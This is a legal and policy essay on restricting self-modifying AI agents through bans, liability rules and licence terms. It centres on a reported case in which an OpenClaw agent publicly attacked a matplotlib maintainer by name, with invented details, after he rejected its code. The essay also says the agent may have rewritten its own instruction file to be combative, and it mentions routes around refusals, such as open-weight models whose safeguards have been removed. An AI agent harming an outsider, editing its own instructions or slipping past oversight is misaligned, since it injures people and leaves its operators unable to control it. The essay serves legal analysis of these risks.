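Copyright covers somewhat more than file matching can detect, but not enough to prevent people from rebuilding removed agent code. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) explains that copyright protects code as written, while protecting what the code does requires a patent. It goes too far in suggesting that copyright stops applying once someone changes the order of operations. US copyright also covers translations, and in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) the Second Circuit accepted that it can protect a program's structure as well as its literal text.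 A port that follows the original file by file might therefore infringe. But the same decision excludes ideas and any structure dictated by efficiency, which make up most of a short agent loop. Anthropic's position is weaker still because Claude wrote much of Claude Code and copyright requires a human author.

A ban therefore has to describe what the software does. The definition that classified all eight test programs correctly already does this, so it covers a rebuilt loop as well as the original, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Enforcing the ban against rewrites would be harder. GitHub can disable thousands of forks after looking at a few, but it would have to read each rewrite to decide whether it performs the forbidden function.

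Even a well-drafted version A would miss some rebuilding, because a person who has an assistant write a loop and then runs it at home has published nothing. Version B would make running it illegal, but nobody else may ever find out. Neither version covers a paper that explains how to build the loop. A legislature could extend the ban to such explanations, but that would restrict ideas, and a court would very likely apply strict scrutiny.

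Cheap rebuilding also makes the government's existing ban harder to defend. Under *Turner*, the government has to show that a law will in fact reduce the harm. A publisher could demonstrate in court that a coding assistant can write an equivalent loop for a few hundred dollars, and argue that removing the repository therefore did little to reduce the harm.

### Whether rebuilding makes a ban pointless

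Anyone with an AI coding assistant can regenerate the loop in a self-modifying system, because the loop is short and research papers describe it. It is less clear that they can regenerate the rest of the system, which weakens the argument that a ban on agent code is pointless.

A loop that keeps the best-scoring versions of an agent needs a test set to score them. People filtered the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, and an AI coding assistant can't reproduce that work from a description of the benchmark. However, the benchmark is public, and a ban on agents wouldn't remove it. A company's private tests would be much harder to replace.

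A coding assistant that rebuilds the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop provides only the starting point for evolving agents. The original's best agent came from a run that cost about $22,000, and a new run would produce different agents. The paper describes several of the useful edits in plain English, so a person could request those features directly, but the published results don't show how much of the gain this would recover. The Mendel Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot suggests that a good archive of evolved agents can still be worth having.

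Computing power limits what a hobbyist can do, but this has little to do with the ban. Someone who downloads the original loop needs the same processors or model provider account as someone who rebuilds it.

An evolved scaffold is thus the most expensive part of a repository to replace, while the loop is cheap to rebuild. Version A restricts the loop but probably not the scaffold.

ProgramBench, a benchmark the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, measures how well AI coding assistants can write a complete program from scratch. A government that wanted to defend a ban could run a similar test on the banned agents by giving an assistant only an agent's published paper and comparing the code it writes with the original.

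Refusals by assistants could make rebuilding harder, but they would mostly stop people who give up easily. Providers can train their models to decline certain requests, and a law could require them to do this for self-improvement loops. However, such requests can look like routine software work, and a model that refused all requests that look like these would frustrate many ordinary customers. Codex evidently helped rewrite a rival's leaked scaffold. Someone who was refused could switch to one of the thousands of open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed, though a weaker model might write a loop that doesn't work.

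Most of those people may never try to rebuild anything. If regeneration were as easy as the strong argument assumes, the more than 100,000 users who starred Claw Code would have had little reason to do so, because each could have asked an assistant for a private version. A star is only a bookmark, but the number suggests people still prefer a finished program that someone else maintains. A ban defined by function could have removed Claw Code too, if the program did what the ban forbids.

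## Holding maintainers liable for harm their code contributes to

Courts can make someone pay for the harm a self-modifying agent causes, even if nobody can stop the code from spreading. A lawsuit doesn't require upload filters or home inspections, because it starts with a victim who knows something went wrong. The victim still has to find a defendant. The person who ran the agent may be anonymous, but the volunteers who wrote it often have their names on the repository.

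### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent was built on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that writes its own skills. According to Willison, the change was a minor speed improvement that responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human contributor who understands the code. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that he also thought the code wasn't good enough.

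The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's blog, describes a 1,100-word rant that combined research into his past contributions with invented details. The attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent was active on GitHub day and night. The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

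The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to the operator, the agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts and used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator told it to blog frequently and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator did not read the attack before it appeared, and kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

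The agent's personality came from SOUL.md, a text file that it read at the start of each session. The file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned. OpenClaw's default version contains a similar invitation. The operator doesn't know when that instruction appeared, so the agent may have written it.

The redrafts of versions A and B would probably not have covered this agent, because they apply to software that changes its own code, whereas SOUL.md is a set of written instructions. The sandbox didn't help Shambaugh either, because it protected the operator's data, while the agent attacked him through accounts it had permission to use.

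### Suing the operator

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that anyone had pursued a legal remedy. If Shambaugh sued in the United States, the obvious claim would be defamation. He would have to show that the post made a false statement of fact about him and that the defendant was at least negligent. The post's invented details are a better basis for a claim than the line "It's insecurity, plain and simple", which is probably opinion, and nobody can prove an opinion false.

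The operator is the best defendant because they gave an agent a blog, told it not to ask and never checked what it was about to publish. The agent can't be a defendant. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors cited in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, argue that AI agents have no intentions, so the law holds the people or companies behind them responsible.

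California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to OpenClaw's maintainers as well as the operator, but it doesn't make either of them liable. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault.

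Shambaugh would first need the operator's name. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over account records, but many US courts require evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Even then, the records might lead only to a disposable email address. A lawyer who couldn't find the operator would consider suing the maintainers next.

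### What the maintainers owed a stranger

OpenClaw's maintainers neither wrote nor published the post, so a defamation claim against them would very likely fail. The alternative is a negligence claim, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm that the breach caused. US courts generally recognise a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical injury or property damage. They are much more reluctant to do so when the only harm is to reputation or finances, so this claim would probably fail too.

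If the agent had instead retaliated by breaking into Shambaugh's heating controls, and his pipes had frozen and burst, the maintainers would have more trouble denying that they owed him a duty of care. The next question would be whether they had been careless.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a tort law paper that discusses the matplotlib incident, proposes a standard of care for developers under which an agent should ask for confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences. Yao notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations. A plaintiff could cite these approval requests as evidence that a safer design was practical.

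A traditional test of negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose that 300,000 people run an agent, and each year one in 100,000 of them has an accident that a confirmation prompt would have prevented. If each accident costs $20,000, the three accidents cause an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Writing the prompt might take $2,000 worth of a maintainer's time, so leaving it out looks negligent. But if each user also spends five seconds answering each of ten prompts a year, together they lose about 4,200 hours, worth $125,000 at $30 an hour. That is more than the expected loss from accidents, so leaving the prompt out no longer looks negligent. These figures are invented, but a real court would also have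 to decide whether to count users' time.

Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and they treat this as one reason nobody is accountable. This is less of an obstacle for a claim about a particular default setting, because the project's Git history usually shows who wrote the setting and who accepted it.

### The operator's choices and the agent's edits

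The plaintiff also has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. An operator who writes "dont ask me" would probably have switched off a confirmation prompt, so the maintainers could argue that adding one would not have prevented the harm. This is probably their best defence, and it doesn't depend on how the agent modified itself.

A later act by another person can also break the chain of causation, especially if it was unforeseeable or deliberately harmful. The agent's edits to SOUL.md are harder to classify, because the agent isn't a person who could take over the maintainers' responsibility. A court would probably ask whether such edits were foreseeable. If a framework encourages an agent to rewrite its own personality, some bad rewrites are foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this one.

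Shambaugh estimates how likely each explanation of the attack is. The table applies his estimates to the version with the burst pipes, where a negligence claim is more likely to succeed.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Case against the operator | Case against the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, on combative instructions from the operator | 75%, together with the next row | Strong | Weak, because the operator chose the instructions |
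| The agent acted alone, after making its own instructions combative | 75%, together with the previous row | Fairly strong, because nobody was supervising it | Stronger, because the default file invited such edits |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | Very strong | Very weak |
| A person did it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | Very strong against that person | None |

A civil plaintiff has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not. On these odds, Shambaugh could show that the agent acted alone. But to show that self-editing was responsible, he would need the second row to account for more than two-thirds of the 75%, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere between the first two rows.

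A history of changes to SOUL.md could settle the question. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers kept such a record for their agents' code, but none is known here. Yao suggests that when logs are missing, courts should draw an unfavourable inference against whoever controlled the logging. That could encourage maintainers to record self-edits by default, although an operator could still delete the record.

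Yao's broader theory is less convincing. Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent with a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's wrongdoing. If the agent abandons the goal, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Applied rigidly, this rule would reward operators for supervising their agents less and make volunteer developers liable for the resulting harm. Yao partly avoids this problem in the matplotlib case by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

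### Free software and the "as is" disclaimer

A product-liability claim can succeed without proof of carelessness, but in most states it applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. That usually excludes volunteers who give away code. Courts have also not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but that app came from a company. Product-liability claims normally cover injury and property damage, so even if OpenClaw counted as a product, they would suit the burst pipes better than the blog post.

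OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage. This may defeat a claim by a user such as Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs whose inbox OpenClaw deleted, because users accept the licence when they use the software. Shambaugh did not accept the licence, and an agreement between two people can't waive a third person's right to sue. Nguyen and colleagues describe the licence as disclaiming all liability across the supply chain, which accurately describes its wording but overstates its effect on people who haven't accepted it.

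### Skill authors and model providers

OpenClaw users can install skills other people have written. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that these create supply-chain risks, and Nguyen and colleagues report vulnerabilities in more than 26% of community plugins. There is no evidence that an added skill contributed to the attack on Shambaugh. The agent used GitHub's ordinary command-line tool, so someone who wrote an unrelated skill would have no connection to the harm. If a skill had published every draft without asking for approval, its author would be in much the same position as the framework's maintainers, but would share responsibility with fewer people.

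The model providers have more money, but a claim against them is also difficult. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim. People who read the attack on Shambaugh had seen no such warnings. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) notes that the case failed on fairly conventional grounds and left larger questions open.

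Section 230 protects hosts from claims about other people's content, but it may not protect a company whose own model wrote the text. Shambaugh would still have to find out which company's model wrote it, and the operator switched between models from several companies.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product-liability law for AI. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as "introduced" at the end of August 2026.

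The bill would strengthen a victim's legal position. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* describes a "developer" as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. If a scaffold counts as an AI system, that definition could include a volunteer. Developers would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings. They would also be liable for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, though a maintainer could argue that nobody sold the code.

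Under the bill, an operator who substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer too. Rewriting SOUL.md might be a substantial modification, but the operator could claim that the agent made the edits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, the bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, which could weaken the "as is" disclaimer even against users.

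The National Law Review notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A volunteer could therefore be sued over code published years before, with no chance to withdraw it or buy insurance.

### Europe's new product-liability rules

EU law is clearer about volunteers' liability. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It therefore can't cover the version of OpenClaw behind the February attack.

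The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. But one of its recitals, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, treats "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. This distinction is hard to apply to Python agents, because the source file is also the file that runs. A court would probably look at whether someone supplied a working program or only text to study.

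The question rarely matters for hobbyists, because the directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission wanted to avoid hampering innovation or research (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). As under the Cyber Resilience Act, supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, 2024).

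Suppose a company in Munich sells a home assistant with OpenClaw inside, and the agent rewrites one of its skills and deletes a customer's family photographs. The company is liable if the product was defective, even though volunteers wrote the faulty code, and it can't exclude that liability to the customer by contract. The volunteers aren't liable under the directive, because they never put a product on the market.

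The company can still be liable when an agent has modified itself. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release, and a manufacturer that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for that behaviour. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them once the customer shows that they are likely. This would help a customer whose agent has overwritten the code that caused the loss.

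The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes, but not damage to reputation. If the Munich company's product had attacked Shambaugh in a blog post, he would need a different legal claim unless the attack had also caused one of the harms the directive covers.

In Europe, a lawsuit against a hobbyist maintainer would depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Claimants therefore have to prove causation under the ordinary rules of the country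 concerned.

### The Tornado Cash prosecutions

Maintainers might also fear prison. In the best-known prosecutions of open-source developers, the defendants were two developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that North Korean hackers used.

US prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violate sanctions. They alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion. In August 2025, a Manhattan jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that in 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges in October. At the time, Storm was asking the judge to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence. He maintains that he only wrote open-source code for a system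 he didn't control.

Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The statement is reassuring for a hobbyist who publishes a self-modifying agent, but it is a policy on prosecutions and doesn't change the law. The department later asked to retry Storm, which is consistent with the statement only because prosecutors claim that he knew about the crimes and helped.

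Another developer, Alexey Pertsev, was living in the Netherlands, where a court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that the software ran by itself, but the judges rejected this because he and his colleagues had designed it without effective barriers to criminal use. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

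The Dutch reasoning is more worrying for agent developers because, like Tornado Cash's developers, they release software that runs without them, and some know that its safeguards are easy to remove. But Tornado Cash's developers stayed involved, including through a website that helped people use the mixer, and they stood to profit from its success. Someone who posts the Darwin Gödel Machine for other researchers provides no service to criminals and earns nothing from their crimes. A maintainer who runs a paid hosting service for agents, and keeps serving a customer after learning of the customer's break-ins, faces much greater legal risk.

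### Deterrence and the loss of volunteers

The case for holding maintainers liable is that their decisions affect many people. A maintainer can change a default for every new installation, and thousands of operators may never open the settings. Operators can also be hard to find or unable to pay damages. If maintainers never face a claim, they have less reason to add safeguards such as a confirmation prompt.

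A company can respond to liability by raising prices, buying insurance or testing its software more. A volunteer who charges nothing can't pass on the cost and may find it cheapest to quit, leaving existing copies of the code without fixes. There is little direct evidence on how many volunteers would leave. Nguyen and colleagues cite related research suggesting that heavy sanctions can discourage people from engaging with accountability, whereas rewards encourage it.

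The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields many volunteers from ordinary negligence claims, but only if they work for a non-profit organisation or a government body. It therefore doesn't cover a hobbyist who publishes code independently through a personal GitHub account.

A legislature could protect volunteers without excusing every bad default:

> A person who publishes software free of charge, and not in the course of a business, is not liable for harm that results when someone else runs it, unless the publisher (1) intended the harm, or (2) knew that a default setting had contributed to similar harm and kept that setting in a later release.

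If OpenClaw's maintainers qualify as volunteers, this clause would protect them from claims over the first attack of this kind. They could be liable for a second one if they had read Shambaugh's account and still released a new version that invites agents to rewrite SOUL.md without any check. However, a maintainer could avoid liability by ignoring bug reports or by never releasing another version. A drafter could address ignored reports by treating any report sent to the project's published security address as knowledge, but forcing an unpaid person to keep releasing updates would be much harder to justify.

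## Restricting use through licence terms

An agent's author can restrict how people use it without waiting for legislation. Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, so everyone else needs permission, which usually comes as a licence file in the repository. Most open-source licences require little more than keeping the copyright notice. A use restriction adds a list of things nobody may do with the code, even though it is free to copy. The First Amendment doesn't limit these terms, because a private author writes them.

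### Why a use restriction isn't open source

A licence that restricts use doesn't meet the standard definition of open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out any licence that stops people from using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". Research on self-improvement is such a field. The definition also requires a licence to allow modifications, which a ban on self-modification would limit.

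Even a licence term that forbids only what the law already forbids can conflict with the Open Source Definition. Under the annotated version of the definition, a licence may warn people about export controls but may not make compliance with them a licence term.

A licence that forbids self-improvement probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act. A publisher that adds this restriction as a precaution could therefore lose the exemption, although the exemption makes very little difference for an ordinary coding agent.

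### Responsible AI licences

The best-known use restrictions are in the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), first proposed in 2018. The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use a model or program for any purpose except those the licence lists, while the ResearchRAIL versions allow only research. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, forbids using the model "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

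Meta released its Llama models with a similar list. The Llama 2 licence also forbade people to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. This clause restricted competitors but permitted self-improvement, since people could still use Llama to improve Llama. The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, restricts the use of ordinary software too, forbidding uses that violate human rights.

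These licences are common for models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories used them at the end of 2023. A later paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It reports that 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. These must be percentages of the licensed models, since 61.5% of all the models would be more than the number with any licence. That would mean about 79,000 models had use restrictions.

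The number of restricted models has therefore grown, but their share may have fallen, because the same researchers earlier measured it at over 20%. Some developers have also switched between restricted and open licences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion, an image model, went from a restricted licence to an open one and back.

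Use restrictions are less established for source code. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that generates custom licences, and people used it to make 308 licences in about 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, but users chose fewer restrictions for code than for models.

### What the agents' own licences allow

AutoGPT, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and OpenClaw have no stated limit on autonomous or self-modifying use, although some of them have other limits.

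- AutoGPT has two licences. According to AutoGPT's readme file, its newer platform for building and running agents is under the Polyform Shield License, and everything else is under MIT. EliteContentMarketer's *AutoGPT*, a software review, describes the Polyform restriction as a ban on competing with the project.
- In the Darwin Gödel Machine's readme, Zhang and colleagues warn that the program runs untrusted code written by a model, which could behave destructively. Users accept that risk, but the readme doesn't tell them to supervise the agent.
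- Hyperagents has the same warning and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A company can't use it to improve a product, but a hobbyist may leave it running unattended for a month.
- OpenClaw is under MIT, in the name of the OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that now develops it.

If one of these projects added a restriction to its licence, the restriction would apply only to new versions. People who received OpenClaw under the MIT licence keep their rights under it and can fork the last unrestricted version.

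### A term against unsupervised self-improvement

A new project could start with a restriction such as this:

> You may copy, change and run this software provided that you do not let it change its own code, or a copy of that code, and keep the changed code for later tasks, unless a person has approved each change.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a loop under this licence. A start-up downloads it, switches off the approval prompt, runs it for a month and builds a product with the evolved agent. Only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, so the hobbyist can sue the start-up for it, but a regulator or a stranger whose computer the agent damaged can't. In a project with many contributors, each person usually owns the lines they wrote unless they have signed over the copyright, so it may be unclear who can sue over which part.

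An American author also has to register the copyright before suing, which few hobbyists do when they upload code.

### Breach of contract or copyright infringement

The hobbyist's remedies depend on whether the restriction is a condition of the permission or only a promise by the user. Breaking a promise is a breach of contract, but someone who ignores a condition has no permission for what they did, so they may have infringed copyright.

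The leading case concerns DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran the project that published it. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, used some of DecoderPro's files in his own product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated this as at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continued.

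The Federal Circuit disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Judge Hochberg (2008) noted that the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and that these words usually create a condition under California contract law. She also reasoned that the terms might be meaningless without injunctions, because the harm from a missing credit is hard to value in money. The case went back to the trial judge, who refused the injunction again in 2009 for lack of evidence of actual harm. The two sides settled in 2010.

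The hobbyist's term uses the same words, but they may not be enough to make a breach copyright infringement. Blizzard, which runs the online game *World of Warcraft*, forbade players to use bots. MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels for absent users. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright. Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* explains that the court looked for a "nexus", or connection, between the broken term and the owner's exclusive rights under copyright. Without that requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

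Glider didn't copy or alter the game's code, but self-modification involves both, and copyright reserves those acts to the owner. A ban on unsupervised self-modification should therefore satisfy the *MDY* test more easily than BigScience's ban on harassment, since using a model to write insults doesn't change the model. Hochberg's opinion also supports the approval requirement, because she accepted that an owner can permit some modifications and forbid others.

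The Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it if this is an essential step in using it. The start-up could reasonably reply that a self-modifying agent can't be used as intended without rewriting itself. The hobbyist would answer that the start-up received only a licence and doesn't own its copy, and that the agent works well with the approval prompt on. Courts have disagreed about when someone who has a copy of a program owns it, so the result is hard to predict.

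### What the hobbyist could win

A court normally awards damages for breach of contract that would put the injured party in the position they would have been in had the other side kept its promise. A hobbyist who gives code away loses nothing measurable when a stranger runs it unattended in breach of the licence, so the award could be close to zero.

Copyright offers more remedies. According to Google, the owner can claim either actual losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. The court can also order the infringer to stop and to pay the owner's legal fees. However, the highest statutory awards require wilful infringement, and an owner who registers only after the infringement begins generally gets no statutory damages or legal fees. Injunctions have also become harder to get since *Jacobsen*, because the Ninth Circuit no longer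 presumes that infringement causes irreparable harm.

The hobbyist can enforce the licence only after learning of a breach. Katzer's breach was visible in a product that he distributed, but a start-up that switches off an approval prompt does so on its own computers. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect that a company's software contains a certain file, but not how the company runs it. The researchers suggest a public forum for complaints, as well as fingerprints or watermarks to help trace a model, but none of these would show whether a person approved an edit. The hobbyist would more likely learn of the breach from a former employee, or from a blog post in which the start-up describes running the agent unattended for a month.

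### When the agent has rewritten the program

The US requirement that copyrighted work have a human author is another obstacle to restricting self-modifying code through a licence. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had submitted with his AI system listed as its only author. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still hold copyright in what they wrote themselves and in their creative arrangement or editing of AI output.

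Code that an agent writes for itself is an unusually clear example of work without a human author. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model also writes the request for each change. Human approval would make little difference, since a person who only approves a change has not written any of it.

The licence could therefore lose its hold as the program changes. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 lines, all written by people, and each change replaces 2% of the human-written lines that remain. After 80 changes in a single line of descent, the number left is

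5,000 × 0.98^80 ≈ 990, or about 20%.

In the United States, nobody would own the copyright in the new lines an agent adds to its own code. Someone who copied only those lines into another program would have a good argument that they didn't need the licence.

But the start-up couldn't rely on this argument. Its first unapproved change broke the condition when nearly all the code was still human-written. Infringement also depends on what someone takes from the original, not on who owns the additions, so copying the whole final program would still copy 990 protected lines. New lines that closely follow the old ones might infringe as well.

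The human-written parts of a loop can also stay unchanged. The Decoder notes that Hyperagents can't modify its outer optimisation loop, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the rules for choosing parents were fixed. Anyone running either system needs that code. Many of the Darwin agents' edits added new tools and left much of the old code unchanged, so the 2% in the example may be too high.

The licence is weakest against a third party who receives only the evolved scaffold and removes the remaining human-written lines, perhaps with a coding assistant. Contract law doesn't help much, because that person may never have agreed to the licence.

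Some projects may also have started with code that no human wrote. OpenClaw welcomes AI-assisted contributions, and its contributor list includes accounts named "claude" and "google-labs-jules[bot]". An owner who registers a copyright has to exclude any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, which requires a record of who wrote what. Self-modifying agents can have better records of this than ordinary projects. According to a technical note on the Hyperagents code, the system saves each generation as patch files that record line-by-line changes. However, the person who runs the agent keeps those files, and that person may be the defendant.

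### Compliance departments and platforms

McDuff and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that use restrictions of this kind had not been tested in court. Such restrictions can still influence people who would never face a lawsuit. Many companies scan the software they use for licences that their lawyers haven't approved, and these scans can identify a licence but not how an agent runs. An unusual term may lead a cautious company to reject the program altogether, even for supervised use that the licence allows. Restrictions most affect companies that already have lawyers, while a hobbyist at home is unlikely to read the licence file.

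McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". If a public buyer adopted that preference, a developer would have a commercial reason to include the restriction.

A use restriction also gives an author grounds to send GitHub a copyright takedown notice against a fork that violates it. An author who published under MIT has no copyright complaint about a fork that deletes the approval prompt, as long as the fork keeps the copyright and licence notice. If the licence required every copy to keep the prompt on by default, deleting it would break a condition, and anyone could see the deletion in the fork's history. A takedown notice works only against public copies, and the fork's owner could restore the prompt there to satisfy GitHub while switching it off in a private copy.

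Companies that supply commercial models can enforce the same ban more directly, by putting it in their own terms and closing the accounts of users who break it, without suing anyone. They would still have to recognise the loop, though, and their terms wouldn't bind people who run downloaded models. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, the family that the Mendel Gödel Machine used, among the prominent models released under open-source licences without use restrictions.
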